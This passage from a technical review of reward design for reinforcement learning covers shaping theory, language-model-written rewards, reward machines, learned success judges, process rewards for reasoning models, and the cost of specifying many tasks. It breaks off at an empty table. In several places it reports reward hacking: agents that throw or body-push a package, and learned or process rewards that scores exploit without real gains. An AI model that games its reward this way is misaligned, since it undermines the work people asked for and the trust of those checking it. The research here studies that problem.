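The theorem holds for any potential, including a useless one. If Φ is the same everywhere, the agent gets no guidance. If Φ is high in a dead end, the agent will keep going there until experience outweighs the hint. The ideal potential for a state is the best return the agent can expect from it, though a designer who knew those returns would already have solved the task. With that potential, the shaped value of every state is zero under perfect play, so the agent only has to compare the expected shaped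 rewards of its next moves.

Designers therefore have to estimate. Ng and colleagues tested a grid in which each step costs 1 and a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time, and otherwise in a random one. An agent can expect to advance about 0.8 squares per step, so they set Φ(s) to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. A square eight moves from the goal gets a potential of −10. In a harder version, the agent has to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. One potential for this task is:

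Φ(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

Here n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. If t is 40, collecting a flag raises the potential by 8.

One formula of this kind can cover many tasks. The distance formula works for any goal square on the grid, and the flag formula works wherever the flags are. Neither helps with opening a drawer. Potential-based shaping makes guidance safe, but someone still has to write the guidance for each kind of task, as engineers did for Meta-World's 50 tasks.

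### How much exploration a good hint saves

The 1999 theorem also doesn't cover how much experience a useful hint saves. Gupta and colleagues studied this by modifying UCBVI, an algorithm that counts how often it has tried each action in each state. UCBVI adds a bonus to its estimates for actions it has seldom tried, so it keeps exploring those that might still turn out well. The modified version, UCBVI-Shaped, also receives a rough guess Ṽ(s) at the best return from each state s. The true best return must be at most β times this guess, for some fixed β ≥ 1.

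UCBVI-Shaped scales the exploration bonus by the guess Ṽ(s) instead of by the maximum rollout length, so the bonus fades sooner. It also caps its estimate of a state's value at βṼ(s), which lets it rule out whole regions.

Suppose an agent is at a junction in a maze, where going left leads to the best possible return of 10. The guess for the first state on the right is 4 and β is 2, so the right side can be worth at most 8. The algorithm's estimate for going left will almost certainly stay at 10 or above. After a few tries, the agent stops going right, and it never has to explore the states it can only reach that way. If β were 3, the cap would be 12 and the agent would have to explore the right side too.

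Gupta and colleagues prove an upper limit on the agent's regret, its total shortfall compared with perfect play from the start. The main term of this limit grows with the square root of the number of states, but with shaping, that number includes only the states that the guess can't rule out. Ruling out half of a maze therefore reduces the main term by about 30%, and the scaled bonus can reduce it further.

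The proof covers tasks with finitely many states and assumes the algorithm knows the reward function. The algorithm also uses the hint in a special way, so the result doesn't directly apply to an ordinary agent with extra terms in its reward. In experiments in small simulated mazes, the modified algorithm learned faster than plain UCBVI. The advantage was largest when the agent started between two corridors and only one led to the goal. It was much smaller with a single corridor, where there was little to rule out. Moderate errors in the guess made little difference, but large ones slowed learning, especially where only a few paths led to the goal.

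The researchers made these guesses by multiplying the true best return from each state by a random factor. This is a reasonable way to test how accurate a hint has to be, but it doesn't show that a designer could produce a hint that good for a new task, let alone for thousands.

### Language models as reward designers

Supporters of dense rewards can now answer the objection that these rewards take a lot of work to write, because a language model can write them. Ma and colleagues introduced an early example, Eureka, in 2023. Its language model reads the simulator's code and a description of the task, then writes a batch of rewards as short programs. Eureka trains an agent on each reward and refines the best one. Before each revision, the model receives statistics on how the value of each part of the reward changed during training.

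Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that these statistics leave out too much. In one of their tests, a simulated humanoid robot had to push a package gently to a target. The humanoid trained with Eureka's reward threw the package to the target instead, and the statistics did not distinguish the throw from a push. Their system, the Reward Design Agent (RDA), therefore also shows the model what the agent did.

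One of RDA's tasks is to pick up a charger and plug it into a socket. Success requires the charger to be within 5 mm of its final position and within about 11 degrees of the correct orientation. OpenAI's GPT-5 reads the instruction, the simulator code and a picture of the scene. It divides the task into five steps: move above the charger, grasp it, lift it, line it up with the socket, and insert it. It then writes candidate rewards, one of which adds up eight terms, including up to 1 point for moving the gripper close to the charger, 1.5 for holding it, up to 2 for bringing it close to the socket, and 8 for success. Such terms are not potential-based, so the theorem of Ng and colleagues doesn't apply to them.

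RDA trains an agent on each candidate for 50 million simulator steps. GPT-5 then examines images from three attempts by each agent, along with the value of each reward term. It scores every step of the task as 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains the score. The candidate with the highest average becomes the basis for the next round, and GPT-5 rewrites the code to correct the faults it found.

On the package task, one early agent leaned its torso against the package instead of using its hands. GPT-5 concluded that the reward for moving the package outweighed the reward for touching it properly. It then multiplied the reward for forward motion by the lower of the two hands' contact scores, so pushing without both hands earned almost no reward. The humanoid was already delivering the package every time within the first two rounds. Over the whole search, its score for following the instruction rose from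 0.30 to 0.68.

Lee and colleagues compared four kinds of reward on 12 tabletop tasks from the ManiSkill benchmark. A second model, GPT-4.1, watched videos and rated how well each agent followed the instruction:

| Reward | Success rate | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|
| Success condition only | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Dense reward written by the benchmark's developers | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
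| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 |

They also tested four longer tasks for a simulated humanoid. The developers' dense rewards led to a success rate of 0.08, compared with 0.42 for RDA. Eureka's success rate was slightly higher than RDA's, but its instruction-following score was lower, at 0.47 compared with 0.70.

This is strong evidence for dense rewards on these tasks. Lee and colleagues state that the sparse baseline was allowed the same amount of computation as RDA, and it still failed most of the time. The comparison with human experts is less fair, because the developers' rewards were fixed in advance, while the automated methods had five rounds to adapt theirs to the learning algorithm. RDA also uses one vision model's judgement of the videos to choose its rewards, so a high rating from another vision model is partly to be expected.

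The search takes a lot of computation. With four candidates in each of five rounds, RDA trains 20 agents for one tabletop task, which takes 20 to 40 hours on a graphics processor. The humanoid tasks use eight candidates per round, which means 40 training runs and 240 to 360 hours. In tests on the charger and package tasks, the success rate fell from 1.0 with eight candidates per round to 0.51 with two and 0.20 with one. Each search produces a reward and an agent for only one task.

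In both Eureka and RDA, a language model writes the reward that guides the agent, but someone else must first define success. Candidate rewards can use different scales, so an agent's score on its own reward can't be used to pick the best candidate. Eureka compares candidates by success rate instead. RDA chooses by the vision model's scores, but GPT-5 sees the success condition in the simulator code, follows an instruction to include a large bonus for meeting it, and receives the success rate before each revision.

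### Reward machines for sequences of subgoals

A reward made of many weighted terms can give an agent conflicting incentives. Lee and colleagues found that in a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from learning to throw it. A reward machine avoids this by dividing a task into stages, each with its own instruction and reward. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) use foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, to write reward machines from a description of the task.

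Suppose an agent has to unlock a door and pick up a box behind it. The machine starts in a stage whose instruction is to find the key. After every action, a short program checks whether the agent has picked up the key. Once it has, the agent earns a small reward and the machine moves to the next stage, opening the door. The agent receives these rewards in addition to the environment's sparse reward for finishing. Its policy also receives a numerical encoding of the current instruction, so similar instructions, such as picking up a blue key and picking up a red one, produce similar inputs.

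This raises the corridor problem again, because an agent could repeatedly pick up the key and drop it. In the machine for this task, the agent earns 0.1 for picking up the key and loses 0.1 for dropping it. Creus Castanyer and colleagues argue that stage rewards don't change the best policy if no loop through the stages earns a positive total and the reward for finishing exceeds anything the agent can collect without finishing. The gain and loss don't cancel exactly when later rewards count for less, because the loss comes after the gain. But an agent that keeps picking up and dropping the key can't gain more than 0.1 in total, so a large enough final reward still makes finishing the better choice.

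One model writes the reward machine, including the code that detects each event, and another criticises it over several rounds. On three difficult grid-world tasks, an agent trained with the resulting rewards achieved nearly perfect scores. The same learning algorithm made no progress with the sparse reward alone or with a curiosity bonus added. In a 3D world modelled on the game Minecraft, an agent had to collect wood, stone and iron before it could mine a diamond. An agent trained with a reward machine consistently completed the sequence, while one that received a reward only for the diamond made very little progress.

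Creus Castanyer and colleagues also trained a single agent on up to ten XLand-MiniGrid tasks at once, which tests learning many tasks more directly than RDA does. The agent kept a high success rate when it had both the stage rewards and the encoded instructions. With the rewards alone, it learned several tasks but did less well, since it had no information about its current stage. With the instructions alone, its performance fell quickly as the number of tasks grew. Ten is a small number, but the result suggests that guidance becomes more useful as an agent takes on more tasks.

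People still had to help with some of the machines. In the key-and-box task, the model's first machine didn't cover the agent dropping the key, and a person told the model to add that case. In another grid world, the first machine gave too few rewards, and a person suggested rewarding the agent for passing through doors or entering new rooms. For all the Meta-World tasks, the first reward values led the agent to settle into poor behaviour, such as grasping the object without moving it to its target. A person had to rescale them, which is the kind of hand-tuning that automated design is supposed to replace. The Meta-World experiments also compared the machines only with sparse rewards, so they don't show whether the machines are as good as the benchmark's own dense rewards.

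### Skills without a fixed task list

Eureka, RDA and ARM-FM all start with a task that someone has chosen. *CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026) removes that requirement. The system gives a language model an environment's source code and prompts it to invent skills for an agent to learn. Each skill is a short program with a success condition and a list of prerequisite skills that the system has already found.

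For instance, the skill of making a stone pickaxe succeeds when the agent has at least one stone pickaxe. Its program first checks whether the agent has wood, then whether it has stone, and then whether it is near a crafting table. An agent without wood is told to collect some, and earns a reward when it succeeds. If it has wood but no stone, the goal becomes mining stone. Mining stone requires a wooden pickaxe, so the agent may have to make one first. The system repeats these checks after every step and always gives the agent a goal whose prerequisites are met. To add a skill, the language model only has to write the last step and link it to existing skills.

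Easy skills could dominate training, because the agent practises them on the way to nearly everything else. Bornemann and colleagues therefore divide the reward for each skill by the agent's success rate on it and cap the result at 10. A skill that the agent completes half the time is worth about 2 points, and one that it completes a twentieth of the time is worth the maximum of 10.

A language model proposes new skills, and another call to the model rejects those that look faulty, impossible or too similar to existing ones. The system then trains a copy of the agent with the remaining candidates and keeps a skill only if the agent's success rate on it rises by at least five percentage points. It also revises existing skills, for example by adding a missing prerequisite, and keeps the new version if the agent succeeds more often.

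Bornemann and colleagues compared the system with ELLM and OMNI, two earlier methods in which language models propose goals. They also tested a "flat" version of their own skills, which lists every step in advance instead of choosing the next step from the current state. The tests used goals that people had defined, such as collecting a diamond in the survival game Craftax or cooking a sliced potato in AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen. The table gives the median success rate across these goals, with the mean in brackets:

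| Environment | CODE-SHARP | Flat version | ELLM | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax-Classic | 94.8% (67.2%) | 38.9% (44.2%) | 8.1% (39.8%) | 15.8% (39.2%) |
| XLand-MiniGrid | 79.2% (61.6%) | 6.1% (22.8%) | 29.7% (45.4%) | 2.2% (19.3%) |
| AI2-THOR | 66.7% (56.1%) | 33.3% (44.0%) | 0.0% (22.0%) | 0.0% (20.1%) |

The means differ much less than the medians, because the other methods could do many of the easy tasks. CODE-SHARP's advantage is clearest on long tasks. In Craftax-Classic, its agent made iron tools in over 94% of attempts and mined a diamond in 16%, and no other agent did either reliably. It still had trouble with the longest kitchen tasks, completing 6.9% of those that needed at least four steps.

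In a longer experiment on an extended version of Craftax, the system found about 90 skills while its agent trained for two billion steps. The researchers then set the agent four difficult tasks, each with up to 11 parts, and had a language model write programs that selected the skill to use at each point. The agent scored 50.5, about the same as an agent that had trained on the game's own rewards and then practised each of the four tasks (47.9). Agents that had trained only on the four tasks scored 12.2. Unlike these agents, CODE-SHARP's agent had the language model's plans to help it, but the plans alone were not enough, since the flat version used the same ones and scored 14.1.

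These results support dense guidance, but they also make the distinction between dense and sparse rewards less clear. Every reward in CODE-SHARP comes from a yes-or-no success condition. CODE-SHARP guides the agent by linking many of these conditions, so that the agent is seldom far from the next one. A goal language could in principle supply the same kind of conditions, with a language model choosing their order.

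CODE-SHARP also uses success conditions to decide which skills to keep, but here the language model writes the conditions. If a condition is wrong, the agent can get better at the wrong thing, and its rising success rate will count in favour of keeping the skill. A model checks each program beforehand, and tests on human-defined goals provide an outside check afterwards, but the training loop contains no independent measure of success. The programs must also read facts such as the agent's inventory directly from the simulator, which a robot that observes the world through a camera can't do.

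## The case for rewards learned from data

A person can tell at a glance from a camera image whether a drawer is open, but it is hard to write a program that can do this for any drawer in any light. Many goals, such as folding a towel neatly or giving a helpful answer, are easy to recognise but hard to define. Supporters of learned rewards propose collecting examples or judgements of success, training a model to reproduce them, and using the model's output as the reward.

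With *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) faced this problem in commercial video games, which rarely let outside programs read the game's state. To test an agent automatically, the team wrote functions that checked for certain on-screen text, colours or key presses. Some tasks produce none of these signals, so people had to watch videos of those attempts. Success can be easier to recognise than to define, but raters still sometimes disagreed, so the team collected five ratings per video.

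Supporters also argue that one trained judge can serve many tasks. If the judge receives the instruction along with the video, an engineer can add a task by writing a sentence. Unlike a goal language, such a judge isn't limited to a fixed list of predicates.

### Three ways to get a judge

A success classifier estimates the probability that a state counts as success. For the drawer, an engineer could collect images of open drawers, label them 1, and label images from failed attempts 0. A neural network computes a number f(s) for each image s and turns it into a probability:

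p(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f(s)))

Training raises p for the successes and lowers it for the failures. The agent can then receive p(s) as its reward at each step. A half-open drawer may get an intermediate score, which would guide the agent, but nothing guarantees that it will.

A learned reward depends heavily on the examples used to train it. ORIL (2020) trains its classifier on a fixed set of recordings, so an agent can reach states unlike any in the set and get a wrong score. VICE-RAQ (2019) keeps adding the agent's own states as examples of failure and asks people to confirm successes. Mu, Liu and Su (2024) tested both methods on simulated robot tasks in *DrS*, and neither produced a single success. VICE-RAQ failed even though they let it check the true success condition as often as it needed. They suspect that its classifier gave low scores to almost every state early in training, which gave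 the agent as little guidance as a sparse reward.

A preference model learns from comparisons instead. Someone looks at two attempts, A and B, and chooses the better one. The model gives each attempt a score R, and the usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into a probability:

P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, so nobody has to decide how many points an attempt deserves.

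Only the difference between two attempts' scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. If people only compare attempts at the same task, the data don't determine how scores for one task compare with scores for another. A score of 4 for a folded towel may not be better than a 2 for an open drawer, so the training program has to put the tasks on a common scale in some other way.

The newest option is to use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and was trained on vast amounts of both. An engineer gives it a video of the robot's attempt and asks whether the robot carried out the instruction. In principle, this method needs no examples of the new task.

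In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) have such models score each attempt from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means nothing relevant to the goal has changed, 4 means the attempt misses one minor requirement, and 5 means it meets them all. They chose this scale after an experiment on three simulated tasks, in which agents trained with a learned yes-or-no judge did much worse than agents trained with a learned progress score. Agents that received the true yes-or-no result did well, so the sparse reward itself wasn't the problem. The judge's errors were probably more damaging when it could only answer yes or no, since a score that is off by one level out of five is still somewhat informative.

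### One classifier per stage

Mu and colleagues wanted to learn a dense reward once and reuse it on new objects. Many earlier methods train a classifier, or discriminator, to tell the agent's attempts from an expert's demonstrations. As the agent improves, the two become hard to tell apart and the discriminator's output approaches ½ for both, so by the end of training it is no longer a useful reward for training another agent. DrS, short for "dense reward learning from stages", instead separates successful attempts from failed ones, a difference that remains however good the agent becomes.

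DrS also divides each task into stages. When a robot opens a cabinet door, it has to grip the handle, pull the door far enough, and bring it to rest. Short yes-or-no programs, the stage indicators, detect which of these the robot has done. DrS files each attempt under the highest stage it reached. The discriminator for stage k then trains on attempts that got past stage k as positive examples and on those that did not as negative ones. A state that mostly occurs on the way to the next stage therefore gets a high score. If D is the output of the discriminator for the current stage, the reward for arriving in state s′ is:

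R(s′) = k + ⅓ tanh(D(s′))

The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Before the robot grips the handle, k is 0 and the reward lies between −0.33 and 0.33. When the robot is gripping the handle, the reward lies between 0.67 and 1.33, and once the door is open far enough, it lies between 1.67 and 2.33. These ranges don't overlap, so each step in a later stage earns more than any step in an earlier one.

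Mu and colleagues tested DrS on three families of tasks from the ManiSkill benchmark. They learned a reward on some objects, then used it to train a new agent from scratch on others:

| Task family | Objects used to learn the reward | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object and move it to a point in the air | 74 | About 1,600 |
| Turn on a tap | 10 | 50 |
| Open a cabinet door | 4 | 6 |

In all three task families, agents learned better with the DrS reward than with a reward that only counted completed stages. For moving objects and turning taps, the learned reward worked about as well as the dense reward that ManiSkill's developers wrote by hand. Mu and colleagues don't report that it did so for cabinet doors.

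The hand-written reward for cabinet doors took the developers more than a month. It has over 100 lines of code and more than 20 adjustable numbers. The stage indicators have seven lines and one adjustable number, although they also rely on an existing function that detects a grip.

DrS depends heavily on how an engineer divides a task into stages. When the researchers treated moving an object as a single stage, the learned reward failed to train agents on new objects. With two stages it worked, but more slowly than with three. The exact definitions of the stages mattered less. Counting an object as "placed" within 5 or 10 cm of its goal, instead of 2.5 cm, made little difference. DrS learns the guidance within each stage, but an engineer still has to provide the success condition and the order of the stages.

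Mu and colleagues argue that a reward can be reused where a policy can't. A policy for a two-fingered gripper can't control a three-fingered one, but a reward for approaching, gripping and carrying might train policies for both. Their experiments changed the objects but not the gripper, and reused each reward only within its own task family. Nearly all of the more than 1,000 task variants are the same task with a different object.

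### A reward agent shared between tasks

Ma, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Centralized Reward Agent for Knowledge Sharing and Transfer in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, share one learned reward among tasks that differ more. Each task has its own policy agent, which earns 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise in most of their experiments. A central reward agent receives the state and action of every policy agent and produces an extra reward:

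total reward = task reward + λ × extra reward

The weight λ is between 0 and 1. The reward agent also learns by reinforcement, and its action is the number it outputs. Its critic predicts future task reward, and training makes an output more likely when the task then goes better than predicted. The reward agent trains more often on tasks that are lagging or differ from the rest.

In a maze, an agent has to fetch a key and then leave through a door. Although nobody had written rules for either step, the learned reward was highest for moves towards the key until the agent had it, and then for moves towards the door.

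Ma, Luo and colleagues also used versions of Meta-World with sparse rewards. They trained on 10 or 45 tasks, then gave the reward agent five new ones. These are the average returns:

| Reward used in training | 10 tasks | Five new tasks | 45 tasks | Five new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward only | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Separate reward agent for each task | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
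| Shared reward agent | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

On the new tasks, the shared reward agent did almost as well without further training, scoring 0.89 and 0.81. This is better evidence than DrS provides that a learned reward can help with tasks outside its training set, but the new tasks came from the same benchmark and used the same arm.

The advantage over other ways of sharing knowledge is less certain. PiCor, a multi-task method without a learned reward, scored 0.87 on the 10 training tasks, about the same as the shared reward agent, and 0.67 on the 45 tasks. The researchers also didn't compare their reward with Meta-World's hand-written dense ones. The reward agent learns from task rewards, so it can give useful guidance only after some policy agent has succeeded. Because the extra reward isn't potential-based, it could also change which behaviour is best.

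### A vision-language judge on a real robot

Both of these methods need a program that detects success. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues wanted a judge that needs only a video and an instruction. They had plenty of robot recordings, but most showed successful demonstrations, and a judge trained only on successes can't learn to recognise failure.

The researchers therefore turned videos of successes into examples of failure. In one method, a language model changes the instruction but keeps the video. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot then counts as partial progress for "place pepper in the shelf" and as a complete failure for "clean the pot on the stove". This is the reverse of hindsight experience replay, which turns failures into successes by changing the goal. The other method cuts the video off before the robot finishes. The researchers also added real successes and failures that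 people had scored, bringing the total to about 45,000 training examples.

They then used the resulting judge, RoboReward 8B, to train a real robot arm on two tasks in settings that the judge had not seen. The arm started with a policy learned from demonstrations. The table shows how often it succeeded in 20 trials:

| Source of the reward | Put a toy on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 5% | 10% |
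| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

The person gave only 1 for success and 0 for failure, while the two models gave scores from 1 to 5. The person's sparser reward still worked best, so accuracy seems to have mattered more than detail. With 20 trials, though, the person beat RoboReward by only five successes on one task and two on the other. In the simulated experiments, too, more accurate judges trained better agents, with a correlation of 0.83.

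### Agents that practise on tasks from a model

RoboReward still needs someone to choose the tasks. The SIMA Team used a model for that too. Its SIMA 2 agent is a version of Google's Gemini model that plays 3D games from the screen, using a keyboard and mouse. In the first round of reinforcement learning, the team trained the agent on tasks with hand-made success checks and added shaped rewards to some of them. For ASKA, a Viking survival game that the team had kept out of training, Gemini both chose the tasks and provided the rewards.

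One copy of Gemini suggests a task that looks achievable from the current state of the game. The agent attempts it, and another copy watches the video and scores the attempt from 0 to 100. The score takes into account whether the agent finished the task and whether it did anything unnecessary, and a score of at least 50 counts as success. The agent then trains on its scored attempts and tries again. The team chose the scoring instructions by comparing Gemini's scores with people's preferences between pairs of attempts.

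The team first tested the scoring on a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. At first the agent succeeded on less than a quarter of them. After several rounds it scored above 50 on every task, and its average was higher than the average for people who had played the game for hours. But Gemini provided both the training reward and these final scores, so some of the rise could come from behaviour that Gemini scores too highly.

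A second experiment provides a better check. After the agent had practised on tasks that Gemini set, people instructed it to progress through the game. It built a shelter within an hour and got much further than the original agent. The game's rules determine whether a player can build a shelter, so lenient scoring can't explain that result. After training in artificial city scenes, the agent also scored higher on most tasks in natural landscapes where it hadn't practised, though Gemini was again the judge.

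### Scoring the steps of a language model's reasoning

The same choice arises in training language models to solve mathematics problems. An outcome reward checks the final answer, and a process reward scores the steps that led to it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, describes outcome rewards as easy to obtain where a checker exists, but sparse. Process rewards give more feedback but are harder to collect.

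A process reward model is a learned model that scores each step of a solution. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines a step's score as the probability that the solution so far will lead to a correct answer. People can label the steps, or a program can estimate this probability. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method in which a language model finishes the solution many times from the same point, and the step's score is the share of correct answers. If six of eight continuations succeed after the first step but only one of eight after the second, the scores are 0.75 and 0.125, and the second step probably contains a mistake.

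DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, rejected this approach for its R1 model. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes a training method that uses fixed rules instead. The model writes 16 answers to each question. A program compares the final answer with the correct one or runs the model's code on test cases, and a second rule checks the format. The training algorithm, GRPO, then compares each answer's reward r with the rest of its group:

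advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers are correct and receive a reward of 1 while the others receive 0, the correct answers get an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. With this method, an early version of R1 improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition.

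DeepSeek's researchers avoided learned rewards for reasoning because they had found them prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining the reward model would have added cost and complexity. They had tried process rewards early in the project but, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research projects develop, gave them up partly because it was hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether it was correct.

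DeepSeek-R1's researchers used learned rewards where no rule was available. To reward helpfulness, they trained a preference model on 66,000 pairs of answers. The preferences came from another DeepSeek model, which judged each pair four times with the answers in random order. The researchers used this reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because training on it for longer could lead to reward hacking. In that stage, R1's score on ArenaHard, a test of chat quality, rose from 75.6 to 92.3, while its score on AIME, a math competition, rose only from 78.1 to 79.8. The preference model's training data used ArenaHard's prompt format, which may have contributed to the ArenaHard gain.

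Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) give process rewards more support in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*. They trained a very small language model on school mathematics problems. It answered 63.7% of the test problems correctly when the reward was the share of correct steps, compared with 53.8% when only the final answer counted. But in a sample of 45 problems, only 22% of the step-rewarded model's solutions were logically sound, compared with 40% for the answer-only model. A reward weighted 90% on steps and 10% on the answer did almost as well on accuracy (61.1%) and much better on soundness (60%). A program checked the steps against worked solutions, so these results support dense rewards more than learned ones.

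In medicine, *FaithMed* (2026) reports that rewarding individual reasoning steps added 5 to 6 percentage points to the accuracy of two small models that had already learned from examples. A single process score for the whole attempt helped little or made the models worse.

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) combines an answer check with a process reward model. GRPO learns nothing from the rewards when every answer in a group is wrong, because no answer is better than the average. For a small model, this happened on 46% of the problems in one training set and 83% in a harder one. VeriGate uses the answer check when some answers are right and others wrong, and the process reward model only when all are wrong. This raised average accuracy on six tests by about 20% for the small model and 12% for a larger one.

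The process reward model was less reliable on harder problems, where it gave low scores to many correct solutions. VeriGate therefore uses it where it is probably least accurate. The improvement suggests that a rough score is better than none when every answer is wrong. But when Agrawal and colleagues trained directly on the process scores, those scores rose while the share of correct answers stayed flat.

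Labelling steps is expensive, as *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) points out, so researchers also train process reward models from final answers alone. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that labels each step of a solution, then predicts whether the final answer is right. Its reward depends only on that prediction, but checking the steps helps it predict correctly. With 3,200 labelled solutions, a small model learned to judge steps better than GPT-5.4-Instruct. As in DrS, a sparse success condition provides the data for a dense reward, so these methods don't help with tasks where nobody can check the result.

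### What replaces the code

Learned rewards reduce the code that engineers write for each task, but they need data:

| Learned reward | What an engineer adds for a new task | What the judge learned from |
|---|---|---|
| DrS | Nothing for a new object; stage indicators for a new kind of task | Attempts on 4 to 74 objects, and 100 to 200 demonstrations |
| Shared reward agent | A success condition | Attempts at up to 45 other tasks |
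| RoboReward | An instruction | About 45,000 scored examples |
| R1's helpfulness reward | A prompt | 66,000 comparisons |

Gaps in the data can be hard to notice. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues trained a smaller judge without the failure examples they had made from videos of successes. On recordings from the one type of robot for which they had real failures, its average error stayed at about 0.8 levels on the five-level scale. Across the whole benchmark, the error rose from 0.85 to 1.45, which a developer who tested the judge only on that type of robot would have missed.

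Even good judges are unreliable outside familiar settings. The same researchers tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 examples that people had checked. GPT-5's average error was 0.28 levels on recordings from one laboratory and 1.37 on those from another. RoboReward 8B had the lowest error overall, at 0.67, but was off by 1.39 on a two-armed robot. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But the results weaken the claim that one judge can serve every task, because an engineer can't infer from a good average whether the judge will work on the next task.

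Errors are also harder to find in a learned reward than in code. An engineer can spot the loophole in the corridor's rule of 3 points for every move to the right by reading the rule, but nobody can find a similar loophole by reading the eight billion numbers inside RoboReward 8B. The engineer has to test the model on human-labeled attempts at the new task, including failures that look like successes.

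## What each additional task costs to specify

An engineer who adds a task to an agent's training has to write a reward for it and check whether it rewards the right behavior. The engineer can do both by hand for ten tasks, but with a thousand, the work per task largely determines which kind of reward is practical.

### A cost account

The cost of specifying N tasks has three parts:

total cost = F + N × (w + v) + T(N)

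F is the fixed cost of what the tasks share, such as a goal language or a trained judge. For each task, w is the cost of writing the reward and v is the cost of checking it. T(N) is the cost of tuning the N tasks against one another so that the agent learns all of them, not just those with the largest rewards.

| Kind of reward | Fixed cost | Writing, per task | Checking, per task | Tuning between tasks |
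|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals from a goal language | Tests for basic facts, and a generator | Almost nothing | Automatic trial runs | Low, but not zero |
| Shaped rewards written by hand | Low | High for each new kind of task | At least one training run | High, unless the rewards share a scale |
| Dense rewards written by a language model | A search program | A success condition and many training runs | Part of the search | High, because each reward has its own scale |
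| Learned judge | Examples and training | An instruction or a success condition | Attempts that people have labelled | Depends on whether scores are comparable |
| A separate program check for each task | The software the agent works in | Moderate to high | Repeated revision | Mostly balancing difficulty |

The effort needed to specify a task varies enormously. XLand's generator produces new goals with almost no additional work, while ManiSkill's developers spent more than a month on one reward for cabinet doors. RDA takes 20 to 40 hours of computing for each tabletop reward, so a thousand would take 20,000 to 40,000 hours at that rate.

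The amount of work also depends on what counts as a task. Yu and colleagues created Meta-World partly because researchers were testing agents on very narrow sets of tasks, such as running at different speeds. One reward formula with the target speed as a variable covers all of those, so the engineer writes it only once. Meta-World has 50 kinds of task, and McLean and colleagues test each with 50 goal positions, so 50 reward functions cover 2,500 variants.

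Tuning time can grow faster than the number of tasks. McLean and colleagues report that a training run takes about 6 hours with ten tasks and 25 hours with fifty. Suppose an engineer gives each task a weight and tries one new value for each weight in turn. Only relative weights matter, so ten tasks need nine runs, or 54 hours. Fifty tasks need 49 runs, or 1,225 hours, which is about 23 times as much computing time.

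### Meta-World's two sets of rewards

Meta-World's first rewards took little work to write, because the developers adapted one six-step reward to every task by deleting steps. But on some tasks, an agent could optimise the reward and still rarely complete the task. The rewards were also badly scaled. According to *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Advantage Weighting* (2020), the poor scaling hurt training even for agents that learned a single task, and made results more sensitive to the algorithm's settings.

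The developers then wrote 50 mostly new rewards with four aims:

1. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, should be able to reach a high success rate on each task within 20 million steps.
2. The reward should not prescribe motions that the success condition doesn't require.
3. The rewards should differ as little as possible in scale.
4. Each reward should depend only on the current state. The old reward broke this rule because it remembered whether the gripper had already closed.

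The developers found it hard to meet the first three aims at once. PPO eventually reached a success rate of roughly 90% on at least 45 of the 50 tasks. The new rewards still contain hints about important intermediate states, such as whether the gripper holds the object, but very little about how to avoid obstacles.

The first aim gave the developers a clear test for each reward, but a single trial of all 50 rewards takes up to a billion simulator steps. The developers improved weak rewards by adding constraints until PPO did well enough.

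They built the rewards with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A constraint such as "the gripper holds the block" has a value of 1 when it is satisfied and a value closer to 0 the further the state is from satisfying it. To require two constraints a and b at once, the developers used a formula called the Hamacher product:

a and b = ab / (a + b − ab)

Alternatives were combined in a weighted sum. The result was multiplied by 10 because PPO learned better with a maximum reward of 10 per step than with a maximum of 1.

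Suppose the constraint for holding the block, a, is 0.8 and the one for having it near the mark, b, is 0.5. The product is 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44, so the reward is 4.4. If the grip becomes perfect, a is 1 and the formula reduces to b, so the reward is 5 and depends only on the block's position. Because a satisfied constraint has no further effect, a developer can add one that keeps the arm away from an obstacle without changing the reward when the arm is already clear of it.

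XLand's reward formula combines its tests in a similar way, but each test returns only 0 or 1. The second set of Meta-World rewards is therefore close to a goal language whose tests return graded values. The shared method gave all 50 rewards a similar scale, which reduced the work of tuning, but the developers still had to choose constraints for each task and train an agent to check them.

McLean and colleagues compared the two sets of rewards using methods that differ in how tasks share a neural network. These are the success rates for three of them:

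| Method | 10 tasks, first rewards | 10 tasks, second rewards | 50 tasks, first rewards | 50 tasks, second rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
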